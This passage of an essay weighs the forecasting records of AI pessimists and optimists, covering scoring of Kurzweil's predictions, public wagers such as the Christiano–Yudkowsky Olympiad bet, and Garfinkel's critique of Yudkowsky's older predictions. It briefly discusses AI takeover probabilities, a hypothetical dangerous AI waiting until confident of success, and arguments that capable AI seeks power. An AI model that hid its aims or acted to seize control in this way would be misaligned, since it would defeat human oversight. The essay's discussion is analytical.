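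The two percentages cover different sets of predictions, although Luu writes that the sets are exactly the same. His 7 percent is 4 out of 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 percent. With a few debatable additions, Luu's count rises to 7 out of 62, or 11 percent. Some of the gap therefore comes from the choice of predictions.

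Much of the remaining difference comes from how strictly each grader scores. Kurzweil's 127 successes include 12 that he called essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two, while Luu counts a near miss as a miss. Luu marked wrong the prediction that telephones would translate between languages in the early 2000s, because the technology was still hopeless in 2010. A more generous grader might give partial credit because phones can now do it.

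*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) offers a cleaner comparison. Armstrong recruited volunteers to mark 172 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Among nine people who volunteered directly, 42 percent of the marks were "true" or "weakly true". In a separate group recruited through a volunteering website, 30 percent were. In both groups, slightly more than a tenth of the marks were "cannot decide".

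Armstrong also had to decide what counted as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. By those marks, Kurzweil scored 50 percent on this passage, and his only credit was for predicting that most local roads would not change.

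Armstrong thought even 30 percent was far better than chance, since most of the predictions were quite specific. When readers asked what the chance rate would be, nobody had a good way to calculate it. One reader suggested collecting new predictions from Kurzweil and immediately asking ordinary people which ones they agreed with, as a baseline for judging his accuracy ten years later.

Because Armstrong's two groups differed by 12 percentage points, a fair comparison of AI pessimists and AI optimists requires the same graders to mark both. If one set of graders finds a pessimist right 42 percent of the time and another finds an optimist right 30 percent of the time, the two forecasters may be equally good.

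### Forecasts of extinction

Forecasts of human extinction also have a problem that no choice of graders can fix. If one comes true, nobody is left to score it, as MondSemmel, another commenter on Jotto999's post, pointed out. So every extinction forecast that people can check has been wrong, and this would be true even if the forecasters had judged the risk perfectly.

The asymmetry also discourages pessimists from naming dates. A user called lc argued that a prominent pessimist who publishes dates can only lose, since being right means everyone is dead and being wrong gives opponents a way to dismiss the next warning. swarriner replied that Yudkowsky's name was already synonymous with AI doom, so vagueness wouldn't protect him, and that vagueness also made him harder to rebut in good faith. Both points seem right. Pessimists have a reason to avoid dates, but readers can't credit them for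 forecasts they didn't make.

Years without a catastrophe count against a pessimist only to the extent that the pessimist expected one in those years. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who spent decades predicting disaster from overpopulation, said in 1971 that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000, according to a passage that Luu quotes. Taken literally, this means a probability of at least 50 percent. If he meant exactly 50 percent, England's survival only halves his weight relative to someone who was nearly certain of it, even though his prediction now looks ridiculous. If he meant 95 percent, it cuts his relative weight by a factor of 20.

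Many AI pessimists, including Soares, predict catastrophe only if AI passes a certain level of ability. Suppose a pessimist and an alignment optimist both think there is a 10 percent chance each year that AI becomes better than people at all scientific research. Neither expects a catastrophe before then. If AI reaches that level, the pessimist gives a 90 percent chance of catastrophe within the same year, and the optimist gives 5 percent.

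Five years without a catastrophe are no evidence for either forecaster if we know that AI did not cross the threshold in that time. Both gave each year a 90 percent chance of no crossing, and both were sure that such a year would be safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A reader who knows this but looks only at survival would wrongly favour the optimist. The pessimist gave each year a 9 percent chance of catastrophe (a 10 percent chance of a crossing times a 90 percent chance that it leads to catastrophe), and the optimist gave it 0.5 percent. On those figures, each safe year favours the optimist by 0.995 ÷ 0.91, or 1.09 to 1, and five of them by about 1.6 to 1.

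In the sixth year, AI crosses the threshold and no catastrophe follows. The pessimist had given this a 10 percent chance and the optimist 95 percent, so the optimist's relative weight grows by a factor of 9.5. A reader who began with equal weights should now put about 90 percent on the optimist. This year shifts the weights far more than the previous five, when AI was below the threshold. If catastrophe had followed, the ratio would have been 18 to 1 in the pessimist's favour, but no one would have survived to update their weights.

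The result depends heavily on how long the pessimist allows for a catastrophe. In the same thread, Habryka said he expected a dangerous AI not to strike until it was confident of success. If the pessimist spreads the 90 percent evenly over the ten years after the crossing, and the optimist does the same with the 5 percent, the first safe year favors the optimist by only 1.09 to 1. A pessimist who never specifies a threshold or a period can always say that the danger is still to come, like the pundit with his recession. An optimist can cheat by declaring that AI has crossed the threshold when it hasn't.

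MondSemmel also questioned whether survival should be treated as evidence at all. Only survivors can check whether humanity survived, and philosophers dispute how far this should weaken any conclusion they draw. The doubt applies less to smaller disasters. An AI-caused accident that killed a million people would leave plenty of people to score forecasts, and a pessimist who expects such accidents to come first could publicly make forecasts about them that come true.

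### What a fair comparison would contain

A fair comparison would start with a common set of questions, half proposed by pessimists and half by optimists. Everyone would answer all of them, so that nobody could build a good record by choosing easy questions or leaving out failures. Most questions should be ones on which the two camps expect to disagree. Some would be conditional questions about what will happen within two years if AI reaches a named level of ability, and the rules would have to specify who decides whether it has.

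Participants would state probabilities, and the organisers would keep a dated record of every revision so that they could compare the views people held at the same time. They would treat questions that depend on the same advance as a group. A panel that didn't know who made each forecast would decide the outcomes, and its members would disclose their own leanings, as Luu does before grading anyone.

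Researchers scoring older predictions written in ordinary prose could also check their graders by giving half of them each prediction with its meaning reversed. If 60 percent of one half accept that a technology is in common use and 60 percent of the other half accept that it isn't, the wording is too loose to support a score.

Some existing records meet parts of this standard. Herman Kahn's 1960s book *The Year 2000* lists 100 technology predictions, and Richard Albright assessed all of them in 2002, according to Open Philanthropy's notes. Assessing the whole list prevents cherry-picking, but nobody from a rival camp answered the same questions. Metaculus records probabilities and dates under published rules, but its users choose which questions to answer.

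Tournaments come closest to a fair score because participants answer the same questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, readers can also compare participants' scores with their risk estimates. But many of the best-known people in the debate have no such scores. Yudkowsky had no resolved predictions on his Metaculus profile when niplav checked in 2022, and his closest equivalent to a registered forecast was a bet.

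## Public wagers

Public bets on AI meet many of the requirements for a fair comparison. Both sides must agree on a question, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer before anyone knows it, and neither can quietly forget a prediction that turns out badly.

Readers still learn less from a money bet than from a pair of published probabilities. If someone stakes $1 to win $4, readers learn only that the bettor puts the chance of winning at 20 percent or more and that the person who accepts puts it at 20 percent or less. The two might believe 60 and 2 percent, or they might believe 21 and 19, in which case the result should hardly change how much weight readers give either of them. Readers can calculate credit in bits only when both bettors state their probabilities, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did.

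### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary school students. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to write proofs for three problems. Human graders give each solution up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and roughly the top 8 percent of contestants win gold.

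In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on while debating how AI would develop. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge, which is to build a system that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then noticed that the challenge required developers to release their system openly before the contest. He thought this could make a correct prediction fail for a silly reason, so he restated his claim to cover only whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025.

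After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold in any of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work under the challenge's time limits. When Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if he was right. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 percent.

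Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. To avoid later arguments about which problem was hardest, he chose problem 6, unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, problem 3 would count instead. The second exception mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which was algebra, but failed on problem 3, which was combinatorics. Yudkowsky never gave his own probability for the hardest problem, so the result couldn't show which of the two men was the better forecaster.

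If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16 ÷ 8 = 2, or 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favor. If none did, it would be 92 ÷ 84 = 1.095, or 0.13 bits in Christiano's favor. If each man had $1,000 and they bet against each other by the Kelly rule, they would settle on a price of 12 percent, with Christiano risking $333 and Yudkowsky $45. A gold medal would leave Christiano with $667 and Yudkowsky with $1,333.

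Yudkowsky had more to gain from this bet but was less likely to win it. If the true probability was 8 percent, Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1). If it was 16 percent, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 bits. Either man would need at least twenty similar, independent bets to gain one bit on average. Christiano wrote that such updates are "slow going" and that he would have preferred a larger set of bets.

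In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42, according to a statement quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. Google announced a gold medal too. Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, quickly raised the chance of a "yes" to 93 percent. The market resolved to yes after Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky earned his bit, but his forecast wasn't especially good. One commenter under Christiano's post had forecast 30 percent, which scores 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's forecast and 1.9 bits better than Christiano's. Another had guessed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16 percent. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred to be closer to 50 percent and have Yudkowsky make the surprising claim.

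Christiano's post originally said that a win should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. A commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by 1.05 instead. Another user pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, while readers want to know whose model of AI is right. Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky did not have particularly careful views on the question. He moved the sentence to a footnote and agreed that doubling would be unreasonable as a recommendation.

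Both sides of this bet were pessimists by the standard applied earlier to Hubinger. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and Yudkowsky's figure is about 99.5 percent. A reader who treats these as estimates of the same event and starts by weighting them equally would move from 61 percent to 74 percent after giving Yudkowsky the full bit of evidence. With the commenter's factor of 1.05, the estimate would rise by only about one point.

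### What the medal was evidence of

Christiano wrote down in advance what he would conclude from a gold medal. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30 percent to 50 percent. He would also take the medal as a sign that his error bars were too narrow and that Yudkowsky had a point in calling the future hard to predict.

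He expected it to show much less about why the two men disagreed. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, and described the bet as a crude test of one intuition about that field. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result could not show who was better at extrapolating trends. And because companies had invested little in the field, a jump there would not contradict his belief that progress is smooth in areas where many people compete.

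Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was weak evidence of AI's abilities because the problems happened to be badly suited to measuring them. It uses the difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated problem 6, which neither company's model solved, at 50 and the other five, which both solved, at 5 to 25. In May, Google had reported that a model solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, and its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. Five of the problems were therefore easier than ones AI could already solve, and problem 6 was much harder than any it had solved before.

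Epoch AI credits the models with reliability because each produced five complete proofs in a single attempt, written in ordinary mathematical prose that no computer could check automatically. But Epoch AI saw little new ability in the result.

This is a good reason not to change one's mind much about AI in July 2025, but it has less bearing on the bet. Epoch AI compares the medal with what people knew that spring, while Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021. If the medal was unsurprising by then, it was because AI had already become much better at mathematics than Christiano had expected. The person who gave the medal the higher probability still gets the credit for predicting it.

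### Why the two found so little to bet on

Christiano had also wanted Yudkowsky to name something he thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could take a comparable risk. They found no clear disagreement of this kind that would resolve "before the end of days".

Yudkowsky, however, commented that he had already named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: middling programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model, or the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended. Such a doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

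Christiano was willing to bet on growth, and offered a 25 percent chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of real economic growth above 10 percent a year before 2045. But Yudkowsky expected AI to become dangerous before it transformed the economy, so growth would be ordinary for a long time and neither man would win. Yudkowsky could win early only if catastrophe was visibly close, for example if growth jumped so abruptly that there was no time left for four years above 10 percent. Christiano called it unsatisfying to pay out just before the end under rather arbitrary conditions.

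They disagree mainly about the last stretch before very powerful AI and expect similar things until then. Two people in this position can argue for years without finding a bet that pays out while money still matters. Christiano didn't expect a decisive result anyway, since he thought events usually leave worldviews "modestly undermined" and seldom falsify them.

### Bets against rapid progress

Capability sceptics find bets more easily because they disagree with almost everyone else about the near future. A 2022 post gave a more than 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this estimate strongly overstated and offered to bet against it.

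Matthew and Tamay listed seven tasks that they thought would be trivial or very easy for AGI. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, their main bet was at even odds that no more than one event on the list would happen by January 2026. One event was an AI scoring above 80 percent in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic fields. Another was a score above 90 percent on MATH, a collection of competition problems. A third was a company using hardware worth $1 billion to train a single model.

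Two people accepted the bet. On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Matthew Barnett conceded almost three years early. He had not technically lost, but he thought he very probably would, and he did not think winning on a technicality would be interesting. Tamay Besiroglu conceded in December 2023.

The bettors chose events that made a win more informative than a loss. If AI had failed at tasks trivial for any AGI, the people expecting AGI soon would clearly have been wrong, but success at those tasks was compatible with AGI being years away. The loss showed only that the bettors were wrong about some exams and budgets, so a commenter went too far in arguing that, after the concession, everyone should accept the original claim and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029.

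Losing bettors can also explain away a result. When a new model did unexpectedly well on MATH, one of the two bettors wrote that he had mainly learned how easy the test was. The previous record of 6.9 percent came from a version of GPT-2, and nobody had tried the larger models. Another user replied that the new score should still shorten his timeline. Both were probably right, since the low record had misled people about both the test and what existing models could do.

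Barnett also bet on the other side. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams, and it earned a D. Caplan bet Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five out of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm that March, and Caplan lost. Barnett therefore lost one bet because he expected too little and won another because he expected more than Caplan, both largely because of GPT-4. His record would look mixed, even though both results are consistent with expectations between Caplan's and those of people expecting AGI soon.

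The blogger Scott Alexander won a smaller bet about whether image generators would learn to draw scenes with several objects in the right relationships, such as a raven on a woman's shoulder with a key in its mouth. He announced victory too early in 2022, then announced it again in 2025. *Open Thread 390* reports that his opponent, Vitor, conceded but complained that Alexander had slightly shifted the terms to get around the models' limitations. Gary Marcus, who was not a party to the bet, called the bet a straw man and suggested that the models might have seen the prompts before. Alexander answered that OpenAI's model could also draw new scenes of about the same difficulty.

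In 2022 Marcus challenged Elon Musk to bet $100,000 on whether AGI would arrive by 2029, with five tasks as the test, including following a film's plot and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk didn't respond. In 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. If AI can do eight out of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. The list includes writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

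At those odds, Brundage needs to be at least 91 percent confident to expect to break even. Marcus needs only a 9 percent chance that AI will fall short, so his side of the bet would make sense even for someone who expected AI to succeed. If Marcus wins, Brundage should lose a lot of credibility as a forecaster, but the win would be little evidence of Marcus's own forecasting skill.

The settled bets with Barnett, Besiroglu, Caplan and Vitor all went to the side that expected faster progress. They are weak evidence of general forecasting skill because the same improvement in large neural networks probably decided them all. However, they count against people who expected this improvement to stall. None tested whether powerful AI can be kept safe.

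### Bets on the economy

Many capability sceptics would rather bet on economic statistics than on exams. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the American economy within three years. In a passage that Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer explained that terms such as AGI are vague enough for people to keep changing the criteria, while unemployment and wages are measurable.

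DeBoer listed 17 conditions, quoted in full in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander*. Most looked extremely generous to him. He could still win if, on 14 February 2029, unemployment were at 18 percent, share prices were down 60 percent and real output was down 30 percent. But every condition had to hold for him to win. If each had a 97 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all 17 holding would be only 60 percent. Traders on Manifold put his chance of winning at 61 percent, and the economist Kling put it at about 60 percent.

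The traders probably reached their figure another way, because many of the conditions would fail together in a severe crash. Several were particularly worried about the condition that no occupational category in the official statistics would lose half its jobs. If this included narrow occupations, deBoer could lose because companies stopped hiring translators, even if the rest of the economy was unchanged. One reader who replied to deBoer asked how often any category had halved within three years in the past, and nobody seemed to know.

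A disaster unrelated to AI could also decide the bet. In a comment under Kling's post, deBoer pointed out that the pandemic had pushed unemployment to 15 percent only a few years earlier. He had found it hard to set thresholds that only an AI revolution would cross.

Alexander declined the three-year bet but offered the same bet for 2036. In a reply quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he said his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few more years. Kling also expected deBoer to win over three years, but thought many of deBoer's benchmarks would be breached within six or eight. So if the economy is normal in 2029, deBoer will have been right about a prediction that Alexander did not dispute.

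A group that did disagree settled on a bet in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 percent in a year before the end of 2033. The odds imply a 20 percent chance of that. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes how the bettors dealt with the problems with deBoer's offer. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. They specify which official estimate settles a close result, and they count only humans in the population, even if statisticians someday include AI systems.

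Caplan has a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky's side breaks even if the combined probability of those two outcomes is 17 percent. Quadrupling would take growth of about 7 percent a year for twenty years.

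Karnofsky is undecided about whether AI will be dramatically good or dramatically bad, and he wins the bet in either case. An alignment optimist who expects abundance and a pessimist who expects a collapse could both take his side, so the bet tests only Caplan's belief that nothing dramatic will happen soon. It also leaves out the worst case, because the stakes are void if either man dies.

Some pessimists might prefer the sceptics' side of a growth bet. Yudkowsky considered rapid growth before the world ends more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. A pessimist who expects AI to take control before it affects output much could agree with Moll about American growth up to that point. If Moll wins, people who expect AI to transform the economy gradually should lose credibility, but this kind of pessimist might not.

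### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets on human extinction can never collect, so the optimist usually pays at the start and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world survives. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 on these terms. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

At first sight the odds imply a 50 percent chance of doom. Yudkowsky received $100 and expects to pay back $200 multiplied by the chance of survival, so he breaks even if that chance is one half. But the bet is also a loan for thirteen years. Doubling money over thirteen years takes a real return, meaning a return above inflation, of about 5.5 percent a year. If both men can otherwise earn or borrow at a real rate r, and p is the chance of doom, the break-even condition is

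100 = (1 − p) × 200 ÷ (1 + r)¹³

which gives p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2.

| Real interest rate | Chance of doom at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At the highest of these rates, someone with no fear of AI could take Yudkowsky's side, since the bet would be an ordinary loan at the market rate. The risk of default lowers Caplan's break-even point further. At a 2 percent interest rate, it falls from 35 percent to 28 percent if he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Yudkowsky won't pay.

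If the world is still here in 2030, Caplan's credit will depend on the probability Yudkowsky gave to doom by then, which he has not attached to the bet. Suppose Caplan considered doom by 2030 practically impossible. He gains 1 bit if Yudkowsky gave it 50 percent, but only about 0.6 bits if Yudkowsky gave it 35 percent. Yudkowsky may not have meant the bet to reveal a probability, since he said, half joking, that he wanted to use Caplan's famous record of winning bets to save the world.

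Larger stakes make repayment a serious problem. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a €10,000 bet with a deadline at the end of 2027. People discussing the bet considered requiring collateral, meaning assets that the pessimist sets aside to guarantee repayment. One of them argued that this defeats the purpose, because a pessimist who wants to give money to PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt AI development, would do better to donate $X directly than to lock up $2X, which they never expect to see again, to receive $X.

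The pessimist benefits from the bet only if it lets them spend money they could not have spent otherwise. But someone with no spare assets is also less likely to be able to repay. Collateral protects the optimist but takes away much of the pessimist's intended gain. Without it, the optimist must rely on the pessimist's honour and future income.

A pessimist can also borrow from someone who has no opinion about AI. One participant in the discussion could get cryptocurrency-backed loans at about 10 percent interest, but worried that the rate might rise above 15 percent over five years. At 10 percent, the debt grows by a factor of 1.61 in five years, so the loan would be cheaper than a bet that required double repayment. At 15 percent, the debt also doubles. The pessimist repays neither the loan nor the bet if the world ends, so the loan is better whenever its rate is lower. Refusing to bet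 at bad rates is therefore poor evidence that a pessimist is insincere.

The terms a pessimist will accept also depend on what they could do with the money before a catastrophe. If they think a donation today could make extinction less likely, a dollar now may be worth several dollars to them after the danger has passed, so they might accept terms that seem to imply a higher probability of doom than they believe. Another pessimist who is nearly certain of doom might refuse the same terms because they already have enough to live on and see no use for extra cash. Readers can't infer either person's probability from the terms without knowing what that person would do with the money.

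### How much luck there is in one bet

The best-known wager between a pessimist and an optimist about the world's future concerned metal prices, not AI. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper despite a growing population. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them any rise in the total inflation-adjusted price by 1990, and they would pay him any fall. The price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

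The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won a little over 60 percent of them. Simon was lucky to start in 1980, after a decade in which many commodity prices had risen sharply. Ever since he won, people have cited the result as proof that he understood the world better.

Their finding does not show that Ehrlich was right. The ten-year periods overlap, so that a bet starting in 1950 shares nine years with one starting in 1951, and there have been only about eleven separate decades. Six or seven wins out of eleven could easily happen by chance. Ehrlich's larger prediction was also about famine and social collapse, which the prices of five metals measure very badly. It is more reasonable to conclude that this bet could not have shown much about either man's theory, whoever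 won.

Caplan's record shows how much a bet's deadline can matter. He bet that no large member would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month when Britain left on 31 January 2020. A commenter on his post about Karnofsky joked that AI might now multiply world output by only 3.99.

The Olympiad bet appears to have been close, based on Epoch AI's figures. Gold in 2025 required 35 points, the score for five perfect solutions, so losing a single point would have meant silver. The Olympiad normally has two hard problems, but the 2025 exam had only one. Five problems had been that easy only once before since 2000. On a typical exam, the same models might well have solved four problems and missed gold, and Christiano would have gained 0.13 bits instead of losing one bit.

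But Christiano's 8 percent already included the kind of luck the AI companies had in 2025. He wrote in 2022 that an AI with four chances at the contest would quite likely get at least one easy set of problems, and that this possibility accounted for most of his probability of gold. He also described a team that wins a lesser medal one year and then silver or gold the next, depending on its luck.

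## The critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

The Olympiad bet tested a single forecast, but Yudkowsky has made predictions about technology since he was a teenager. The most detailed critique of his older predictions is Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, published in June 2022, soon after Yudkowsky posted an essay known as "Death with Dignity". In it, Yudkowsky said that humanity would almost certainly lose to AI but should work to improve its odds anyway. Garfinkel saw no substantial arguments in the essay and thought it alarmed people mostly because of who had written it. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had recently published hundreds of thousands of words of argument, though another commenter doubted that many readers had finished them.

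Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's risk estimate should carry no more weight than other informed people's. He still thinks misaligned AI may deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival, and he calls even his own single-digit estimate extremely high.

Garfinkel warned that his examples were cherry-picked and that he expected a full review to look better for Yudkowsky. He had not properly read some of the documents he criticised, and Yudkowsky had no time to check the draft, so Garfinkel thought there was about a 50 percent chance he would later want to correct something. He normally disapproves of cherry-picking, but thought it fair here because Yudkowsky's admirers respect him so highly and Yudkowsky often points to his own successes.

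### Nanotechnology by 2010

The oldest charge is about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay last revised in about 1999, Yudkowsky noted that Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for the idea, expected it in roughly 2013, and added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". He considered deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty" and thought the technology could destroy the planet, so he hoped that superintelligence would arrive first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first planned to build AGI itself.

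Others have since made the prediction sound bolder. Shariatmadari (2025) writes in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, a Guardian review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But in the passage Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky gives 2010 as the latest date for the technology to arrive and sets no year for extinction. Bensinger also thinks Yudkowsky may have been certain only that somebody would misuse nanotechnology, not that somebody would kill everyone with it.

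Nobody built the technology by 2010, so Yudkowsky was wrong about the date. Habryka thought this mattered about as much as an old school essay. Yudkowsky was around 20 when he finished the piece and probably 17 when he started it. Habryka admitted that at school he had believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then devote years to an organisation meant to prevent it. Bensinger agreed that this was unusual but counted it in Yudkowsky's favour, because Yudkowsky had acted on his beliefs.

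Garfinkel has the stronger argument here, since a belief that someone builds a career on is better evidence of their judgement than a passing opinion. But only part of the prediction failed. Yudkowsky was wrong to expect nanotechnology soon, but his forecast that people would misuse it disastrously once they had it is still untested, because nobody has the technology. He now expects AI to arrive soon and to be disastrous once it does, and pessimists and alignment optimists disagree mainly about whether it will be disastrous.

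One commenter shared MondSemmel's doubt about treating survival as evidence. Another replied with a hypothetical in which you and your friend Eli are tied up in a room with a strange device. Eli is 99 percent sure that it is a bomb with a 50 percent chance of exploding each minute. Twelve hours later you are both alive, and Eli says that the light fixture looks like a bomb too. The first commenter conceded that survival was evidence against Eli. By Bayes' theorem, ten minutes without an explosion would reduce Eli's 99 percent to about 9 percent. The nanotechnology case is simpler because the machines plainly never arrived.

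### Transhuman AI around 2008 or 2010

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that his institute's AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Habryka pointed out that the same paragraph contains the words "only a guess", and he read the range as roughly a 70 percent interval. On that reading, Yudkowsky gave at most a 30 percent chance that no such AI would exist by 2020. Someone who had given that outcome 99 percent would get 3.3 times as much credit, or about 10 times as much if Yudkowsky meant a 90 percent interval.

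Yudkowsky was also confident in the work meant to produce AGI. In 2001 the institute announced a programming language called Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language could realistically solve. The blogger Gwern Branwen, who has followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, thought the premise was ludicrous at the time and recalls that almost no work went into it. Yudkowsky then wrote a long theoretical paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. By 2005 he was describing a deeper theory to succeed it, one that might let a very small team of brilliant people build AGI. Garfinkel knows of no promising research that builds on any of this work.

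Gwern defended the theoretical work. He said that Yudkowsky never claimed learning-based systems couldn't succeed, only that they would be extremely dangerous and hard to make safe, and that researchers still lack good answers to the problems Yudkowsky raised. That may be a fair defence of Yudkowsky's views on safety, but it does not justify his expectation that a handful of people could build AGI from his theory. Habryka argued that Yudkowsky was young and has disowned everything he wrote before about 2002, but in 2005, when he was in his mid-twenties, Yudkowsky still thought a tiny team might build AGI.

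Another commenter considered an even earlier prediction a success. In 1999 Yudkowsky had written that the most realistic date for AI to surpass humanity was 2020. The commenter guessed that this implied about a 15 percent chance of its happening between 2025 and 2030, when almost everyone else in 1999 would have said zero and the more thoughtful might have said 1 percent. If superhuman AI does arrive in those years, Yudkowsky's forecast will have given it 15 times the probability that the thoughtful sceptic's did, even though its central date was wrong. If it doesn't arrive for decades, the sceptic's forecast will have been better. The percentages are the commenter's own, since Yudkowsky gave none, but they show how a forecast can miss its date and still be more accurate than forecasts of "never" or "not for a century".

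Yudkowsky at first expected too much of AI too soon, but he stopped predicting that it was imminent and later made some errors in the opposite direction. Bensinger suspects that by 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky expected AGI later than most other people who worried about it. Yudkowsky also expected AI to take longer to master the board game Go than his fellow researcher Carl Shulman did. Bensinger concedes that Yudkowsky deserves to lose credit to people who foresaw the success of deep learning, such as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic.

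### Arguments treated as nearly decisive

Yudkowsky recalls that his probability of doom in the early 2010s was "around the 50% range". Garfinkel thinks the arguments available then had too many gaps to support a figure that high, and that they relied heavily on the idea of a sudden takeoff, which Yudkowsky had defended against Hanson in 2008. Habryka thinks the arguments were sound and that 50 percent was, if anything, too low.

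Nothing has happened since to show which of them is right, so this cannot count as a failed prediction. Garfinkel tells readers to ignore the example if they find his criticisms of the arguments unfair. Readers who agree with his criticisms will already have lowered their estimate of the risk because the arguments seem weak. If they also trust Yudkowsky less for having believed those arguments, they count the same objection twice.

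Gwern suggested judging the arguments by how many people they had persuaded. In the 1990s Yudkowsky was nearly alone in taking the danger seriously, and by 2022 organisations were working on it. Garfinkel answered with a hypothetical forecaster who in 2020 gives a 50 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invades Ukraine, most people raise their estimates, but these stay closer to zero than to 50 percent. The forecaster noticed something others missed, but may still have been badly overconfident. Similarly, the growth of concern about AI is good evidence that Yudkowsky was right to raise the subject, but it does little to support a risk as high as 50 percent, let alone 99.

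Garfinkel's other example is the "coherence argument" that Yudkowsky put at the start of a 2016 introduction to AI risk. The argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices between gambles obey a few rules of consistency, the agent acts as though it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. An agent that breaks the rules can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with their original drink and less money.

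Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objects to one argument from this theorem to catastrophe. On that argument, a very intelligent AI will choose consistently, so it will look to people like a maximiser of some utility function, and any such maximiser will seek resources and power. Shah points out that a utility function can reward anything, so a machine that never moves is perfectly consistent if it prefers to sit still.

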